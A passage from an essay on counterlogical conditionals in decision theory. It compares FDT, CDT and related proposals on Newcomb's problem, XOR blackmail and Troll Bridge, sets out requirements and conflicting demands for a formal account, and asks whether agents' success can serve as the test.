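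dollars. Taylor's nonrealist agent would choose to pay if it had to decide at that point. If it decides after seeing heads, however, paying implies losing \$10 and refusing implies losing nothing, so it refuses. An agent with policy-dependent source code compares whole policies and pays.

XOR blackmail shows a different weakness of nonrealism. An honest predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent \$1,000,000. She sends a letter asking for \$1,000 in two cases: the house has termites and the agent won't pay, or it has no termites and the agent will pay. Once the letter arrives, paying implies that there are no termites. Taylor confirms that the nonrealist agent would pay, as an EDT agent would.

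But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is $t$, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1{,}000{,}000t$ dollars, and a policy of paying adds $1{,}000(1-t)$ dollars to that. An agent that compares policies therefore refuses, as long as it doesn't treat having different code as evidence about termites.

| Proposal | What the agent supposes about the \$5 | What someone still has to settle | Choice in Newcomb's problem |
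|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual nonrealism | It takes the \$5, while its choice is still open | Which proofs to trust | One box |
| Policy-dependent source code | It has different code | What else would be different | One box |
| Forgetting | A less detailed model of itself takes the \$5 | What to forget | Depends on what it forgets |
| Primitive options | It chooses an option with no descriptive content | What to hold fixed | Both boxes, if options have no causes |

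Nonrealism and primitive options remove the counterlogical, while pragmatic FDT only limits what the agent can infer from it. A nonrealist agent pays the blackmailer and breaks the plan it would have made before the coin toss. An agent that treats its primitive options as uncaused interventions acts like a CDT agent, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting against an identical copy.

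Policy-dependent source code and forgetting replace the impossible supposition with possible ones, but someone still has to choose which possible supposition to use. Policy-dependent source code comes closest to the advice that FDT's proponents want. To get that advice, the agent must assume that different code would have changed the prediction in Newcomb's problem but would have made no difference to the termites in XOR blackmail.

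## What a satisfactory account must do, and what has to be settled before it is formalised

Researchers have no agreed list of what an account of counterlogicals must achieve. They have stated some requirements outright, and the failures of particular accounts suggest others.

### Nine requirements

1. Some counterlogicals are false and others are true. Williamson begins with two conditionals about whales: if they were fish, they would behave differently, and if they were fish, they would behave just as they do now. These sound like rival claims, but vacuism makes both true, because whales could not have been fish. Non-vacuists want to be able to reject one of them. An agent needs the same freedom, since it can't choose between actions if every conditional about their payoffs is true. It would be no better off if every one were false, as the philosopher Boris Kment holds for logically impossible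 antecedents.

2. Whatever the agent supposes is true under that supposition. David Galles and Judea Pearl made this an axiom for causal counterfactuals in 1998. Impossible-worlds models without such a rule can select worlds where the antecedent is false, so an agent could set out to evaluate two-boxing and end up with the payoff for one-boxing.

3. A true antecedent leads to the actual outcome. This is the one firm axiom in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. It also follows from another of Galles and Pearl's axioms, by which adding something to a supposition changes nothing if it would have been true anyway. Without this requirement, an agent could take the \$10 bill, receive \$10, and go on believing that taking the bill pays nothing.

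4. Unrelated arithmetic stays the same. Nobody seems to have stated this as a general requirement, but MacAskill's world without atoms shows what can happen otherwise. An agent that supposes a different output for $\delta$ still has to be able to add \$1,000 to \$1,000,000. The hard part is deciding what counts as unrelated.

5. Copies and predictors change along with the agent. Benson-Tilsen, in *Desiderata for decision theory*, wants an agent to act as though it controls whatever parts of its environment run or reason about its algorithm, and calls this a key open problem. CDT agents don't meet this requirement, so they defect against their own copies. Many defenders of CDT would reject the requirement, so it can't serve as a neutral test between CDT and FDT.

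6. Probabilities under a supposition stay coherent. Schwarz's objection to FDT relies on this, and an agent that ignores it may expect more money than the boxes could ever hold. But Demski warns against building too much ordinary logic into the rules for counterfactuals. He wants a sentence and its negation to exclude each other under a supposition, but with too many such rules, counterlogicals might become impossible to define.

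7. Rejecting an action is not enough to make a conditional about it acceptable. The five-and-ten problem motivates this, and Benson-Tilsen lists it among his requirements. He imagines an agent that expects bees if it takes the \$10 bill, so it never takes the bill and never discovers that there are no bees. He also sees a conflict with another of his requirements, that an agent should not risk a catastrophe just to gather information.

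8. Further reasoning does not make the agent's estimates worse. Demski complains that in Troll Bridge, an agent that is slightly loose about logic may cross, while a stricter one stays put. The general version goes beyond his complaint and needs some care. In Slepnev's game of writing down numbers, the agent does badly because the human relies on its skill at prediction, which may not be the fault of its counterfactuals. It is safer to require only that correct deductions don't make an agent's estimate of a payoff less accurate.

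9. An agent can learn or compute the answers. Demski wants a theory of how agents learn counterfactuals, because otherwise they have little reason to trust them. In his repeated version of Newcomb's problem, the wrong hypothesis may survive forever. Soares and Fallenstein postpone this requirement by letting their definition of the best action use an oracle.

A conditional can meet several of these requirements and still be useless. Let "if $A$ were true, $C$ would be" mean that PA proves the material conditional $A \to C$. PA proves $A \to A$, so $A$ holds under its own supposition. If PA proves only truths, then $C$ is true whenever the conditional holds and $A$ is true. PA can also prove that an exact copy does whatever the agent does. But an agent left the \$10 bill on the table because it reasoned with this conditional.

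### Four demands that conflict

Let $T$ again be "$\delta$ outputs *two boxes*", where $\delta$ in fact outputs "one box". Let $K$ be the set of sentences that an agent accepts when it supposes $T$, and let $E$ be the finite list of arithmetical axioms needed to work out $\delta$'s output. Four demands on $K$ seem natural:

- The supposition holds: $T$ is in $K$.
- The agent keeps elementary arithmetic: every axiom in $E$ is in $K$.
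- The agent accepts whatever follows: if sentences in $K$ together prove $S$, then $S$ is in $K$.
- The agent doesn't accept everything: some sentence is not in $K$.

No set $K$ can meet all four.

1. $E$ proves that $\delta$ outputs "one box" and nothing else, so $E$ proves not-$T$.
2. $K$ contains $E$ and whatever follows from it, so $K$ contains not-$T$.
3. $K$ also contains $T$.
4. $T$ and not-$T$ together prove every sentence, so $K$ contains every sentence, which the last demand forbids.

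Lewis's argument for vacuism used an antecedent that was itself a contradiction. $T$ is consistent until we add arithmetic, so the conflict here comes from supposing $T$ while keeping $E$.

Any three of the demands are compatible, so an account has to give up only one. $K$ could contain just $T$ and the axioms in $E$, without their consequences. It could contain the consequences of $T$ alone, or of $E$ alone, or it could contain every sentence.

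| Account | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Vacuism | Not accepting everything |
| Proof-based UDT, for an action that PA refutes | Not accepting everything |
| Impossible worlds that obey no logic | Accepting whatever follows |
| Demski's restrictive CDT | Accepting whatever follows |
| Pragmatic FDT, with a fixed set of permitted inferences | Accepting whatever follows |
| Stratified logic, with arithmetic grouped with metaphysics | Some elementary arithmetic |
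| FDT with a hand-drawn graph | The arithmetic that determines $\delta$'s output |
| Giving the name "$\delta$" to another algorithm | The supposition, in its present meaning |
| Replacing $f$ with $f'$, or supposing different source code | The supposition |
| Primitive options | The supposition |

The entry for FDT is an interpretation, because its proponents don't discuss the choice in these terms. Pearl's operation removes whatever normally determines a node's value, and the value of $\delta$ is normally determined by a piece of arithmetic.

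Logically uncertain agents avoid the conflict by not accepting everything that follows from their beliefs, but only until they find the proof. Agents that play chicken with the universe avoid it because PA can't prove what they will do, so step 1 fails. But anyone who learns such an agent's choice can add it to $E$, and then the conflict returns.

Nobody draws every conclusion from what they believe, which may be a reason to give up the third demand rather than the others. We would then need a rule for which inferences to allow, because the agent still has to infer that the box is empty if the predictor foresaw two-boxing. Such a rule seems no easier to find than a rule for which arithmetic to keep.

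Disguised copies create a similar problem. Suppose $\delta'$ is the same algorithm written in another programming language. An agent that supposes $T$ should conclude that $\delta'$ also outputs "two boxes". It could do so by giving two sentences the same truth value whenever PA proves them equivalent. But PA refutes both $T$ and "0 = 1", so it also proves that they are equivalent. Under this rule, supposing $T$ would also make 0 equal 1 and make 7 even. So the agent has to use the equivalence between $T$ and the sentence about $\delta'$ but ignore the one between $T$ and "0 = 1".

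We could require PA to prove that the two programs agree on every input, not just on Newcomb's problem. This requirement excludes "0 = 1", which has no input to vary, but it also excludes a predictor's program that handles only Newcomb's problem. If we instead accept agreement on a single input, any program that happens to print "one box" counts as a copy. The agent therefore needs to know why two sentences are equivalent, not just whether they are provably equivalent.

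### Correct answers or useful ones

If counterlogicals have correct answers, a formal system can get them wrong even when agents that use it do well. If they are only useful, we can judge the system only by how well those agents do. For example, Diffractor's agent crosses the troll's bridge because its designer gave most of the money to an optimistic trader. Someone who cares only about usefulness can be satisfied with that, at least for this problem, but someone who wants correct answers will object that the designer supplied the answer.

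*Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* claims that a single criterion decides which logical counterfactuals are valid. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong treats counterfactuals as tools that people construct for a purpose, and argues that agents don't construct crazy ones, such as expecting the world to explode if they publish a blog post, because agents who did would get worse results.

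tailcalled, in *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, takes a position in between. Causality is real, but counterfactuals are altered versions of a causal system that people make up in order to ask questions about it. This gives ordinary counterfactuals something to be right about. For example, the wiring of a device determines what it would do if its battery were always full. It is less clear what a counterlogical could be right about in this way. When two species at opposite ends of the universe run the same algorithm, no causal fact determines whether one species would change with the other.

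Someone who believes in correct answers needn't think that every question has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* discusses an example that Lewis borrowed from Quine. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither answer seems true. Stalnaker defended the principle that for every $A$ and $C$, either $C$ would be true if $A$ were true, or not-$C$ would be. Lewis rejected it.

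An agent could avoid this by taking the probability of $C$ under the supposition $A$ as the basic notion, instead of a conditional that is true or false. The agent could then give each answer about the composers a probability of one half. A reader suggested something similar in the discussion of Demski's post. Demski replied that the main difference is that a conditional, unlike a probability, can be part of a larger sentence.

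Counterlogical questions may still have correct answers even though the four demands conflict. The obvious principles about sets also turned out to be inconsistent, and mathematicians revised those principles and went on studying sets. But a realist about counterlogicals needs evidence about which of the four demands is mistaken. So far, most of that evidence is intuitions about cases like Newcomb's problem, which decision theorists don't all share.

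### Whether meaning has to come before rules

*Motivating a Semantics of Logical Counterfactuals* (2017) describes an initial expectation that a paraconsistent logic would solve the problem. Such a logic lacks the principle of explosion, so a decision theory could use counterlogicals without deriving everything from them. The post then rejects this as a complete solution. If we chose a logic because it allowed exactly the inferences that seem right, it couldn't justify those inferences. An idealized decision theory also needs a semantics, an account of what counterlogicals mean, so that their meaning can determine whether they are true.

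This is a good objection to choosing rules by their results, but it also applies to many semantics. Kocurek and Jerzak proved that any set of counterfactuals is true in some impossible-worlds model. If we choose which worlds are closest by checking which choice makes the right conditionals true, the semantics is as ad hoc as the logic. It can justify the conditionals only if we have some other reason to call those worlds closest. The post's author does allow for work on logics, and would accept a semantics as the last piece of the theory.

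A reply to the post recommends starting with linguistics, where researchers build models of which conditionals speakers accept and which they find odd. This would help if agents needed the conditionals of ordinary English, but Demski doubts that they do. He thinks people often use counterfactuals to report what a reasonable third party who didn't know all the details would have expected. That is useful for judging other people's behavior, but an agent making a plan also has to evaluate actions it knows it won't take.

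### Whether the answer depends on human judgment

Another commenter on the same post doubts that anyone could state a fully satisfactory theory without referring to human judgment, and compares the problem to specifying what people value. An agent's decision can affect systems that predict it exactly, roughly or wrongly, as well as systems that predict what a similar agent would do. Suppose a prediction about an agent that merely resembles ours is wrong. How much should that prediction change when we suppose a different decision? According to the commenter, the answer isn't arbitrary, but nobody can state it without relying on human philosophy.

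The doubt seems weaker for exact copies, because we can tell from the code that they are copies. It is stronger where pragmatic FDT uses partial mappings and someone has to decide which resemblances count. Human judgment may not settle these cases either. Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since 1969, so a theory that relies on human judgment also has to specify whose judgment counts, and after how much reflection.

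Soares and Fallenstein consider what to do if no satisfactory formal theory exists, or if nobody finds one before people build AI systems smarter than humans. Such a system might work out which decision theory people would have chosen if they had thought about it for longer. But the system has to make decisions to find this out, so its designers would have to trust its existing decision theory at least that far. Another approach, suggested in the reply, is to identify situations where people mostly agree about how to decide, and try to keep the world within them until a more general theory is ready.

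### Whether success can be the test

If counterlogicals are tools, it seems we could compare accounts of them by how well agents do when using each one, but Chris_Leong argues that this test is circular.

1. We reject crazy counterfactuals because agents that use them would do badly.
2. To say that an agent would do badly, we have to compare worlds, since a single world gives us nothing to compare it with.
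3. We also have to decide which worlds to compare. Somebody might consider only our world and a world with unicorns and fountains of gold.
4. We reject that choice because agents that relied on it would do badly in the worlds that *we* consider possible.

An agent will approve of other agents that start with the same set of worlds as it does. In Newcomb's problem, someone who holds the prediction fixed will say that two-boxers do better by \$1,000, and someone who lets it change will say that one-boxers do better.

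However, a theory can fail its own test. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If it remains a CDT agent, both will defect and each will get a payoff of 1. If it first changes itself to cooperate with its copy, each will get 2. CDT therefore recommends that the agent stop following CDT.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. When a CDT agent redesigns itself, it adopts a rule that takes account of predictions based on its new code, but not predictions based on its old code. By the new rule's standards, the agent has no reason to change again. Now suppose a blackmailer has the agent's old code. She can release a virus that will cost them both \$150 million unless the agent pays her \$100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the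 agent can commit itself to refusing.

Soares and Fallenstein want the agent to commit to refusing her, because she would foresee the commitment from its original code and leave the agent alone. The redesigned agent declines to commit because it treats her prediction as fixed. If it is sure that she will release the virus, it would even pay \$49 million to avoid the commitment, since refusing her would cost it \$50 million more than paying her.

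tailcalled looks for a less circular standard in evolution. Evolution tries out many slightly different organisms, and those that reproduce more become more common. This is a fact about what happens, and nobody has to imagine what would have happened otherwise. tailcalled also sketches a proof that agents selected for their results should reason causally. But the proof assumes that an agent's code affects the world only through its output. This excludes Newcomb's problem, where the predictor reads the code, so the argument doesn't help with the cases where CDT and FDT disagree. tailcalled also concedes that some circularity may return once we say that the organisms reproduce more *because* they reason causally.

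Chris_Leong thinks the circularity is acceptable. *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (2022) discusses an argument by Stephen Casper, who imagines someone outside the universe using CDT to choose the code for an agent inside it. CDT recommends giving the agent FDT. Why should we trust CDT's recommendation if we then conclude that CDT is mistaken? Chris_Leong's answer is reflective equilibrium, which means starting from our existing views and revising them until they fit together.

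A simpler answer may be that the person outside the universe can choose any code, and no one has predicted her choice. If she installs different code, the predictor will read different code, for ordinary causal reasons. The antecedents of her conditionals are possible, so she can use CDT without trusting it in the situations where the agent inside will need a different theory. One reader of tailcalled's post suspected that the paradoxes come from self-reference rather than from counterfactuals as such, and Casper's story removes the self-reference.

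Chris_Leong's argument therefore shows that a standard of success needs some counterfactuals, but not that it needs counterlogicals. We can judge counterlogicals using counterfactuals that aren't counterlogicals, which are less controversial, at least when a designer's choice would causally affect everything that depends on the agent's code. We still can't use this method to judge the case of the two distant species, because no designer's choice affects both.

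### The case for formalizing first

The best argument for starting with the mathematics is the history of probability. Philosophers still disagree about whether probabilities are frequencies, degrees of belief or something else, but nearly all of them can use the same axioms. Demski's subjective theory of counterfactuals follows this precedent.

Formal work can also raise questions that people might not otherwise think to ask, such as whether counterlogicals should satisfy reversibility, Galles and Pearl's third axiom. Under this axiom, if adding $w$ to $x$ would lead to $y$, and adding $y$ to $x$ would lead to $w$, then $x$ alone would lead to $y$. Provable material conditionals can violate this. Let $x$ be a trivial truth, and let $w$ and $y$ both be the same sentence, one that PA can't prove. PA proves that the sentence implies itself, so both conditions hold, but PA doesn't prove that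 $x$ implies it.

We wouldn't want reversibility in every case, so its absence from provable conditionals isn't necessarily a defect. Suppose that Ann and Bob each do whatever the other does. If Ann cooperated, Bob would too, and if Bob cooperated, Ann would too. By reversibility, they would both cooperate. The same argument with "defect" shows that they would both defect. Galles and Pearl avoid this contradiction because they assume that their equations always have exactly one solution. Equations for agents that predict one another can have more than one, so anyone who formalizes counterlogicals has to decide how to handle multiple solutions.

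Chris_Leong worries that people who produce a formal theory will feel compelled to defend it, especially if it is beautiful. Probability also had advantages that counterlogicals lack. Gamblers could compare calculated odds with thousands of throws of the dice, but nobody can observe what follows when $\delta$ returns something it doesn't return. The natural axioms for probability are also consistent. The four natural demands on a supposition conflict, so anyone who writes down axioms for counterlogicals has to drop one, and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

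Much of the mathematics can still go ahead. Demski asks which additional axioms would stop an agent from crossing the troll's bridge, which would force it to reason like an EDT agent, and which would lead to a contradiction. These questions have definite answers whether or not questions about counterlogicals do. But using the answers to judge a formal theory right or wrong requires first deciding whether refusing to cross is a mistake, whether the prediction in Newcomb's problem should change with the agent's choice, and whose counterfactuals to use when measuring success.
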